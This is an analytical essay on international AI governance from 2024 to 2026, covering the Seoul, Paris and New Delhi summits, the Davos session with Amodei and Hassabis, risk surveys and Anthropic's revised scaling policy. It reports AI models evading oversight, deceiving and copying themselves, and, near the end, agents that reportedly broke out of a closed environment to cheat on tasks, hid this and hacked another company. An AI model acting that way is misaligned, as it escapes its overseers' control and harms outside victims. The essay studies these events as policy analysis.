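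Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for organisations that want stronger AI governance, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They report that concern rises when the subject is present harms to jobs, relationships or mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. Sunak had not needed a mobilised public in 2023, because he had heard the warning from the people building the technology and had appointed advisers who already believed it.

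## The later summits, 2024 to 2026: Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Governments met three more times in the series that Sunak had started: in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Twenty-seven countries signed the joint text in Seoul, 58 in Paris and about 90 in New Delhi. In Seoul, ministers wrote about losing control of AI more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley Park, but the Paris and New Delhi texts left the subject out.

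### The three texts compared

The Bletchley participants had mentioned only "issues of control". In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers recognised that severe risks could arise from a model's capability or propensity "to evade human oversight". They said a model might do this by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human approval. People may be unable to correct a system that does these things, so the ministers came close to the third premise of the researchers' argument, which the Bletchley Declaration left out. The ministers also wrote that it was necessary to prevent the "misalignment" of highly capable AI agents.

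The day before, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union had met by video link and adopted a milder statement, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). It treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and does not mention models that evade oversight.

The statement from the AI Action Summit in Paris (2025) praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety and called for AI to be "safe", among other things. But the only specific risk it promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", or whether people can trust what they read and see. The declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (2026) called for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and did not use the words "safety" or "risk". Security usually means keeping intruders out of a system, which does little to protect operators if the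 system itself works against them.

None of the three texts describes a race in which developers cut safety work. Competition comes up once, in the Paris text, whose signatories wanted to avoid "market concentration" because they worried that too few companies would control AI. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams to the race makes disaster more likely, so a policy that brings in more competitors could increase the danger unless something else maintains safety. The signatories did not discuss this tension.

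| | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control | Models may evade human oversight, deceive people or copy themselves | Nothing | Nothing |
| Gravest risk named | "Severe risks", including help with chemical and biological weapons | Harm to information integrity | None |
| Competition | Nothing | Avoid market concentration | Nothing |
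| Signed | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries at first, the EU and the African Union Commission | 91 countries and international organisations |
| Leading AI powers missing | China | United States, United Kingdom | None |

### The companies' promise to define intolerable risk

Companies made the most specific promises in Seoul. Sixteen agreed to voluntary commitments on the first day, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Musk's xAI. The Chinese developer Zhipu.ai also signed, although the ministers' statement does not list China's government.

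AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists what each company promised to do. The company assesses its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and explains how it will keep its models below them and what it will do if a model reaches one. If it cannot keep a model below the thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit.

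In principle, this is a sensible response to race dynamics, because sixteen companies that make the same promise have less to fear from one another. But each company sets its own thresholds, so the promise is the same only in form. The text does not specify which risks count as severe, so a company could leave out loss of control altogether. It could also revise its approach later if it publicly explained why. A company with a rival close behind could therefore relax its threshold and still comply.

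Some who welcomed the commitments saw these limits. Yi Zeng, who had chaired a session at Bletchley, said thresholds needed to be "interoperable" across companies and countries. Bengio was pleased that companies had promised to halt models that posed extreme risks, but said regulation would "obviously" have to accompany a voluntary promise.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, reports that by March 2025, a month after the deadline, four more companies had joined the original sixteen and twelve of the twenty had published a policy. The twelve included three of the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least eight companies had therefore missed the deadline. Some may have had little time, since the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records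 that names were added to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began.

The published policies are hard to compare. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions at the Paris summit, notes that developers often set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, and for autonomy, the category closest to loss of control. Participants had trouble translating between thresholds for what a model can do and thresholds for how much risk it creates. If one company will stop when its model can copy itself to another server, and another will stop when it thinks serious harm has become too likely, an outsider cannot tell which is more cautious. METR's count of published policies also does not show whether any company would keep the hardest promise and abandon a model it had paid to build.

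Governments had made a similar promise. The ministers in Seoul planned to identify shared thresholds for severe risk, with the "ambition" of having proposals to consider before Paris. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) presented this as the first agreement of its kind. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan. Officials may have exchanged proposals in private, but judging by the public record, the companies did more than the governments to keep their promises.

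### Vance's speech in Paris

J.D. Vance, the new US vice-president, spoke in Paris on 11 February 2025. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He was there to talk about "AI opportunity". The Spectator printed the full speech, including its best-known line, that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

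He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described the speech as a sign of a widening three-way rift over AI. The German broadcaster DW reports that Vance described buying cheap technology from authoritarian states as "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

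In the speech, Vance kept one of the researchers' two claims, that there was a contest over AI, but he saw the contest as something to win and attention to safety as a handicap in it. Armstrong and colleagues had described a race to explain why the participants would neglect a danger they all believed in. Someone who does not believe in the danger can accept the rest of their description and conclude that his country should go faster.

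Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, defended this position more fully a year later. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled that Vance had sought to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". He praised the administration's AI Action Plan as a strategy for winning the AI race. He argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also feared that governments would use safety as an excuse for central control, and that people would abandon AI as they had abandoned nuclear power.

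The first of these objections resembles the complaint at Bletchley about regulatory capture, and anyone who wants to license developers should answer it. But all of the objections concern the drawbacks of safety policies, and whether they are true doesn't depend on how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor also call that risk speculative, but unlike Kratsios, they explain why.

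### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The United States declined to say why it would not sign the Paris statement. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025) mentions reports that American officials had questioned the statement's wording, which was said to include references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". That would fit with Kratsios's later remarks about "ideological" obsessions with climate and equity.

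A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this explanation five months later in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. Law Gazette wrote that Britain and the United States had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". If both explanations are right, the Americans thought the statement demanded too much, while the British thought it was too vague.

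Some people doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC that it was difficult to tell what in the statement the government disagreed with. Many assumed Britain was following Washington to avoid tariffs. Downing Street denied this, saying "This isn't about the US." Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* also questions the tariff explanation and suggests causes within Britain, where the government had postponed its own AI bill indefinitely.

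Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration makes its official explanation for refusing to sign in Paris harder to accept. The New Delhi text has nothing on global governance and only a passing reference to "potential security aspects". If vagueness about security was reason enough to refuse in 2025, it should have been in 2026. Perhaps ministers had lowered their expectations. It may also have helped that the United States was signing.

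Both countries also renamed the institutes they had set up around the Bletchley summit. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in the same month as the Paris summit, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Brookings, *Sovereignty, safety, and scale*, 2026). The American centre still convenes the international network of safety institutes, and in New Delhi the administration announced that it would develop standards for AI agents. Those standards could help people keep control of agents, though Kratsios presented them as a way to make agents secure and win public confidence.

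### Three explanations for the change

The change of administration in Washington does not explain well why the Paris statement dropped loss of control. The Biden administration had signed the Seoul texts, and Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. But the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, and France had kept the language about sustainability and inclusion that the Americans reportedly disliked. The negotiations were private, so France may have dropped loss of control in an unsuccessful attempt at compromise.

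American influence explains the New Delhi declaration better. The declaration does not contain the words "inclusive" or "sustainable", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. The United States signed it at the same summit where Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings concludes that Washington may accept cooperation as long as nothing is binding. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, is almost identical to the final text, so the wording did not result from last-minute bargaining. If safety was ever in the text, it had been removed at least nine days before the declaration was due.

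DeepSeek is a second possible explanation for what Vance said. In January 2025 this Chinese start-up released a free reasoning model, and shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17 per cent. The release suggested that the American lead was smaller than investors had thought. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead means less safety, which is roughly the position Vance took. His warning about cheap technology from authoritarian states makes most sense as a reply to DeepSeek.

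However, neither DeepSeek nor the new administration is likely to have been the main cause, because the hosts had taken "safety" out of the title before DeepSeek's release and Trump's inauguration. The leaders in Seoul were already looking forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit" in May 2024, eight months before either event. DeepSeek probably affected what people said in Paris more than what the organisers had planned.

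The hosts also had their own ambitions, and a host who hopes to attract data centres has little reason to make the danger of AI the main topic. An Élysée (2025) background note from the week before the Paris summit set out an "assertive European attractiveness strategy" and the hope that European companies would become AI champions. French organisers wanted the summit to bring investment to Europe's AI sector, according to Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). President Emmanuel Macron promoted France's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug" and called for less red tape, while still arguing for trustworthy AI.

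India was more ambitious still and opened its summit to 300,000 people. Brookings called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Indian officials also spoke for many countries that have no frontier developer and fear being left out of AI. For them, exclusion may be a more immediate problem than losing control of a system that an American or Chinese company has built.

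South Korea doesn't fit this explanation easily. It also has AI companies to promote, and two of them, Samsung and Naver, signed the commitments, yet the strongest passage on losing control comes from Seoul. The most likely reason is that Britain co-chaired that summit, under the same prime minister who had hosted Bletchley. In Paris, Britain was only a guest, and its new government complained about national security without mentioning loss of control. The hosts' aims therefore still best explain the turn in Paris, but the subject had also lost its main sponsor, and American opposition then made it harder for anyone to bring it back.

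### The scientific report that kept the subject

The *International AI Safety Report*, which came out of the Bletchley summit, still covered loss of control. Ministers in Seoul welcomed an interim version and looked forward to the final one before the Paris summit. It came out on time, in January 2025, but the Paris statement does not mention it. A second edition followed in February 2026, and Bengio presented it at the New Delhi summit, whose declaration does not contain the word "risk".

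The report could keep the subject because its experts had full discretion over the content. More than 100 of them contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* under Bengio, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated one member of an advisory panel. Britain commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A government can strike out a sentence when it negotiates a declaration, but it can only advise on the report. But this arrangement also means that a government accepts no duty by nominating somebody and need not agree with the findings.

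Between the two editions, Bengio and his colleagues narrowed their definition of loss of control, which makes the term harder to dismiss as a label for any malfunction. The second edition reported that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that methods for managing them were improving but insufficient. The experts also examined thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain ability. Researchers were therefore still studying the governments' plan from Seoul after it had dropped out of the governments' declarations.

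Support weakened even for the report that explains what might go wrong. Bengio confirmed that the United States, home to the leading AI companies, had backed the first edition but declined to back the second. China remained among the backers. The declaration that the United States did sign, a year after Vance's speech, did not contain the word "safety".

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Before then, in the summer of 2026, the G7 countries invited executives of frontier AI companies to join their leaders' discussions at Évian in France, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts. A few weeks later, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Kratsios had accused such forums, in New Delhi, of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear".

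## Davos: how the subject is put to business leaders

On 20 January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, discussed loss of control before business and political leaders at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Their half-hour session, "The Day After AGI", took place a month before governments left the subject out of their declaration in New Delhi. Both men said they would like AI to develop more slowly, but neither offered to slow his own company down.

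### Why Amodei said his company could not slow down

Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, first asked how soon AGI would arrive. Amodei had predicted that a model would match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027, and according to the World Economic Forum's transcript he still thought this was roughly right. He expected models that were good at coding and AI research to help build their successors. Some of his engineers had already stopped writing code themselves. But making chips and training models take time, so he was unsure how fast the process would go.

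Hassabis kept to his forecast of a 50 per cent chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate than natural science, where testing a prediction may require an experiment. He said it might be good to have a "slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting, so that society could get the change right. That would require coordination, and he wanted countries to cooperate on matters such as minimum safety standards.

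Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own. He asked why they couldn't slow down to match it if AGI was only one or two years away.

"Well, you could just slow down," said Minton Beddoes.

Amodei answered that they couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the contest would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident the two of them could work that out.

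His argument has five premises, some of which he left unstated:

1. More time before AGI would make it safer.
2. If American companies slowed down and Chinese developers did not, the Chinese would overtake them.
3. Nobody could enforce an agreement for both sides to slow down.
4. Without American chips, Chinese developers would fall far enough behind for the Americans to slow down.
5. The American companies would then agree among themselves to do it.

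### How well the argument holds up

More time helps only if people use it to solve the problem. Hassabis called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", though he thought it would be much harder if separate projects raced one another. Eight months later, Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligent systems. That is a good reason to want more time, but it makes "very tractable" sound hopeful. Both men expect AI to help cure diseases, so a slower pace would presumably delay cures. They seem to think the added safety is worth this, but neither estimated how much delay it would justify.

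Whether China would overtake the American companies depends on how far behind it is. Amodei said that Chinese developers were moving at a similar pace, which would mean that the American lead was not growing, though the Americans could still have one. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can use its lead to work on safety until the follower is about to pass it. If the American companies were six months ahead, they could take almost six months for extra testing and still finish first. Amodei could reply that nobody knows the size of the lead and that the only sure way to measure it is to lose it. This worry is reasonable, but it supports slowing down a little rather than not slowing down at all.

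His answer also works better for a country than for a company. If Anthropic alone had slowed down, OpenAI and Google would probably have benefited before any Chinese laboratory did. The companies' rivalry would give them reasons to hurry even if China had no chips. In the same half-hour, Minton Beddoes recalled that Google DeepMind had seemed to lag behind OpenAI a year earlier, and that OpenAI had since declared a "code red". Hassabis described restoring a "startup mentality" at Google and getting used to releasing models faster and faster. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown from about $100 million in 2023 to $10 billion in 2025, and that better models bring in more money. Unlike Google DeepMind, Anthropic has no rich parent company to support it if customers leave.

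Amodei said only that enforcing an agreement with China would be "very hard", but the argument needs enforcement to be closer to impossible. Enforcement matters most when each party would gain by cheating. A government that believed it might lose control of its own AI would have a selfish reason to go slowly and would mainly need to know that the other side was doing the same, while a government that thought the danger imaginary would cheat if it could. An agreement therefore depends partly on whether leaders in Beijing accept the warning Amodei gave in Davos, and he did not discuss what they believe.

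The case for withholding chips is stronger, though Amodei defended it with a poor analogy. Minton Beddoes raised the American administration's reason for selling them, which was to bind China into American supply chains. Amodei said this might make sense for telecommunications, but compared selling chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing would profit from the casings. The comparison assumes that advanced AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, which the administration would dispute. It also leaves out that the buyer may have another supplier, such as the Chinese company Huawei, whose chips Amodei himself mentioned. An embargo delays China only while those chips are too few or too slow. It may also make Beijing more hostile, which in the model can cancel the benefit of a longer lead.

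The weakest premise is that the American companies would then reach an agreement among themselves. Amodei spoke of "me and Demis", but OpenAI, Meta and xAI were also developing advanced models. He had just dismissed an agreement with China as unenforceable, yet he relied on one between competitors without explaining who would enforce it. American competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell. The record of the voluntary promises made in Seoul is not encouraging either.

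A better version of the argument is that withholding chips from China could make it easier for the US government to restrain American companies, even though it would not end competition between them. The government can regulate American companies but not Chinese ones, and the usual objection to strict rules at home is that China would overtake. If an embargo removed that danger, Congress would have one less reason to avoid slowing development by law. Amodei did say that governments would need to play some part in addressing the risks.

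At the end, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI took a little longer. Hassabis agreed that this would be "better for the world". "Well, you guys could do something about that," she replied. Both men had taken a position without making a commitment. Amodei went further in an essay that September, calling for the industry to pace itself.

Summaries of the session made the two men sound more united than they were. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attributes the remark about what would be "better for the world" to Amodei and reports that both men favoured restrictions on chip sales. In the Forum's transcript, Hassabis makes the remark, and he never asks for an embargo. An executive who read only the summary might conclude that the industry had agreed on a policy towards China, when only one company's chief executive had proposed it.

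### Who spoke in earlier years, and the council on AGI

In January 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI appeared on a Davos panel called "Technology in a Turbulent World" with Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's chancellor, and the heads of Pfizer, Salesforce and Accenture. Most of the speakers were users or regulators of AI. A year later the Forum held a debate called "The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?" between Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who considers fears of losing control exaggerated. The 2026 session, whose title was not phrased as a question, had two developers on stage and no sceptic.

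Minton Beddoes raised some of the sceptic's objections herself. She thought the title was "slightly getting ahead of ourselves", and asked whether AI might turn out to be a more normal technology, one where latecomers can catch up. Hassabis said it definitely would not. Three sessions from very large programmes can't establish a trend, but they suggest that the organisers had become more willing to treat AGI as something to prepare for.

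The Forum also has a standing group on the subject, the Global Future Council on AGI. Bengio, an author of the main scientific warning about loss of control, chairs it with Akiko Murakami, the executive director of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The role gives him a permanent place in an organisation that business leaders listen to. Benjamin Larsen, who leads its work at the Forum, described the council in a podcast that introduced the recording of the session. The council's members publish short briefing papers on human control of AI systems, international collaboration, and when governments should respond to effects on jobs and the economy.

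The council's working definition of AGI is a system that can perform tasks demanding human-like cognition "in a range of digital settings". Hassabis's definition also includes robotics and work in the physical world. AGI could therefore arrive years earlier by the council's definition than by his, and executives could leave Davos with quite different ideas of how soon to prepare.

Larsen's explanation of another term, "closing the loop", was more likely to mislead. Amodei and Hassabis repeatedly used it to mean recursive self-improvement, but Larsen had told listeners beforehand that it meant a system that acts, observes the result and adjusts what it does next. Agents that handle someone's email already do this to some extent. A listener who relied on his definition would have missed why Amodei said that AI systems building AI systems was the biggest thing to watch in the coming year.

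Loss of control also took up little of the half-hour. Minton Beddoes asked about forecasts, the companies' prospects, jobs, a possible public backlash and relations with China before she raised "one more area", the fear of an all-powerful malign AI. She pointed out that over the past year models had shown they could deceive. Amodei replied that Anthropic had increasingly documented such behaviour and was trying to address it by studying its models' inner workings. He rejected the idea that disaster was certain or even the most likely outcome. But he linked loss of control to racing, much as the researchers had, saying that something could go wrong if developers raced so fast that there were no guardrails.

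### What the Global Risks Report measures

The Forum's annual Global Risks Report tries to measure what leaders and experts worry about. Respondents rate how severe a list of risks, including "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", would be over the next two years and the next ten. The World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) gives the AI risk's ranks for 2024, and its *3 surprising findings in this year's Global Risks Report* (2025) gives those for 2025.

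| Edition | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 30th | 5th |

AI's ranks barely changed from the previous year, yet the World Economic Forum announced its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) with the phrase "AI anxiety soars". The Forum was comparing two lists within the 2026 edition. AI ranks 25 places higher on the ten-year list than on the shorter-term one, the largest rise of any risk. The Nightly's *Tariffs and AI's downside pose top global risks for business* misreported this gap as a rise over time, from 30th place "as of last year" to fifth in the latest rankings. AI had risen only one place on the ten-year list since the previous year.

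In the latest survey, published in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), respondents gave AI an average severity of 3.50 out of 7 over two years and 5.28 over ten, so they evidently thought serious harm was some way off. The Forum suggests that AI may also have ranked low over two years because respondents counted some of its effects under misinformation or armed conflict. When asked to choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 4 per cent chose AI, which placed it eighth. It had not been in the top ten on that question in the previous edition.

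None of these figures measures fear of losing control. The survey defines the risk as negative consequences of AI, intended or not, for "individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies", so people who expect mass unemployment would give it a high score, as would people who expect an AI takeover. Of the 1,302 respondents, 38 per cent came from business, although Entrepreneur headlined its article *This Is the No. 1 Thing 1,300 Business Leaders Are Worried About*. Another 24 per cent came from universities, and most of the others worked for governments, international organisations or civil society.

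The text of the reports changed more than the risk rankings. In 2024 the World Economic Forum's summary listed false information, job losses, military use, cyberattacks and bias as the dangers of AI, without mentioning loss of control. *The Global Risks Report 2024* did ask whether an "arms race" in experimental technologies might threaten humanity's existence, but that question covered more than AI. The 2026 edition has a chapter on AI that states, "The ultimate threat to societies is a loss of control to AI systems."

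That chapter was mostly about passive loss of control, a "creeping, structural shift of power" as AI takes over work people used to do. If AI agents do more of the research on new agents, it said, the companies in charge may stop understanding how their systems work. The chapter also described race dynamics among armed forces, where each major power fears falling behind and has an incentive to deploy AI before testing it properly. It expressed doubt that countries would agree in time on ways to verify one another's conduct.

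However, the chapter gives the "ultimate threat" only two paragraphs and omits it from its three opening points, which are about jobs, people's sense of purpose and military escalation. Most of its advice concerns retraining, social protection and public education, though it also calls for minimum safety standards across countries, with cooperation like that on nuclear and biological weapons. The advice to business leaders may emphasize retraining because a chief executive can arrange that but not a treaty. When the World Economic Forum (2026) explained the finding to companies, it mentioned inequality, false information, military escalation and the uncertain returns on AI investments.

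### What chief executives have told pollsters

The most quoted survey of executives on this question comes from the Yale CEO Summit in June 2023. CNN reported that 42 per cent of the 119 chief executives surveyed there, who included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. Eight per cent chose five years and 34 per cent chose ten. The other 58 per cent said it could never happen and they were not worried.

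The figure shows little more than that the idea had reached the heads of large ordinary companies. The 119 respondents were guests at one event, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The question was about what AI could do, so an executive who put the chance at one in a thousand might truthfully have answered yes. It also didn't distinguish between a system that escapes control and a terrorist who uses AI to make a weapon. The executives answered two weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage. On a separate question, 42 per cent said that people were overstating the danger of an AI catastrophe.

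The Forum's Executive Opinion Survey is much larger and includes only business leaders. Between March and June 2025, more than 11,000 of them in 116 economies picked the five risks most likely to threaten their country over the next two years. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked first in three countries and in the top five in 20. American executives put them fourth, behind an economic downturn, declining health and false information, according to Risk & Insurance's *Business Leaders Elevate Social and Technology Risks Alongside Economic Concerns* (2025).

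That is far above AI's rank of 30th over the same two-year horizon in the Global Risks Report. The surveys can't be compared directly, because one covers threats to a country and the other covers severity for the world. Still, the gap suggests that American executives were thinking of near-term risks. Few people expected to lose control of AI by 2027, but companies could already see AI affecting their staff and customers.

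Two later surveys found more concern about AI, but neither was a poll of executives. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) says AI has become experts' top concern, ahead of climate change. The United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries and found that worry about AI and other frontier technologies, including the concentration of power, "rose sharply". Climate inaction remained the most important risk in that survey.

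Company disclosures to shareholders are another source of evidence, because American law requires listed companies to disclose the risks that matter to their business. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in October 2025 that 72 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12 per cent in 2023. The most common was damage to their reputation, at 38 per cent, followed by cybersecurity at 20 per cent. These disclosures are mentions, in the sense used here. Lawyers include risks so that investors can't complain later that nobody warned them, so a disclosure doesn't show how much the board worries about a risk. Companies also have little reason to warn shareholders in particular about a disaster that would affect everyone.

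### Jobs, hackers, competitors and control

An executive who says that AI is a major risk may be thinking of at least four things, and they call for different responses.

Jobs get the most attention. Amodei repeated in Davos that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. Hassabis expected new jobs to make up for early losses, though he saw the first signs that companies were hiring junior staff more slowly. Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026) reports that in a Forum survey published that month, 57 per cent of chief economists expected AI to cause net job losses over ten years and 32 per cent expected gains. Companies can prepare for job losses by retraining people or hiring differently, whether or not people ever lose control of AI systems.

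The Global Risks Report treats cyberattacks as a separate category and placed them sixth in its two-year ranking, far above AI. Companies already have budgets and staff for cybersecurity. Some of that spending would also help against loss of control, since limiting what an intruder can reach also limits what a misbehaving AI agent can reach. But a company can hire security engineers to guard against criminals without taking a position on whether AI could escape its developers' control.

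Fear of falling behind competitors has the opposite effect. Nearly four in five of the chief economists expected AI to bring meaningful productivity gains in the United States and China within two years, with large firms benefiting soonest. A board that hears this has good reason to adopt AI quickly, and may describe slow adoption as its greatest AI risk. If it buys more from Anthropic or Google, it adds to the revenue that funds more capable models. An executive's anxiety about AI can therefore help speed up the race that Amodei and Hassabis said they wanted to slow.

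## The AI companies in 2026: competitors who ask to be slowed

Five weeks after Amodei said in Davos that American companies couldn't slow down, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Over the following months, agents built by OpenAI hacked another company, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow the technology down, and rival chief executives agreed in public that the industry needed one. By the end of November, Anthropic had put off training its next model for at least six weeks and was asking Congress to impose longer waits on the whole industry.

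### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It contained "if-then" promises like those companies later made in Seoul. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would not train it further or release it without stricter safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

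The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, the company said it faced a "collective action problem". If one careful developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix lists the situations in which its response depends on its competitors.

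| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it still has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

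In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, which is roughly the situation Amodei had described in Davos. Anthropic now promises to be only as careful as its lead allows, which is how the leader behaves in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who wrote that the new policy avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses asked his crew to tie him up because he knew he would be tempted. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are moving fast, since a company with no competitors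 could pause without having promised to.

Competition was not the only reason for the change. In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped to use each threshold as evidence to persuade governments, but ambiguous evidence made a weak case. It also found that safety had made little progress in Washington, and that some of the safeguards it had planned might be impossible for one company to build. Williams and Freund also mention that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it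 would then have to pay for expensive safeguards or pause.

The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to fully define its fourth safety level before releasing a model under its third. In May 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had released such a model without doing so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone involved in the original policy, lists a substantial voluntary pause as "not a core goal".

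Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause, and they came to think that honesty about its limits was better than a promise it would not keep. This is a fair defence of the new policy, but it also means that for more than two years the industry's best-known safety promise protected people less than many of them believed. In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff use, and a list of goals it says are "not hard commitments".

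Williams and Freund worried that other companies would treat the change as permission to weaken their own policies. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, which Amodei did nine months later.

### The break-in and the staff letter

In June Anthropic suggested a system for governments and developers to decide together when to slow down, as Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. About a week later, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

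Connor Martin, a former Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, thinks the break-in frightened the industry because the agents had organised themselves, broken out of a closed environment to cheat on their tasks, and concealed what they were doing. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he writes that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology". This is looser than Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, but the break-in had a victim, whereas researchers had previously seen such behaviour mostly in staged experiments.

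Some press coverage described the break-in inaccurately. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* called it an "experiment", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* placed it in a "joint project" between OpenAI and Hugging Face. Readers of these accounts would think that two partners had run a test that went wrong, and might wonder why Amodei was so alarmed.

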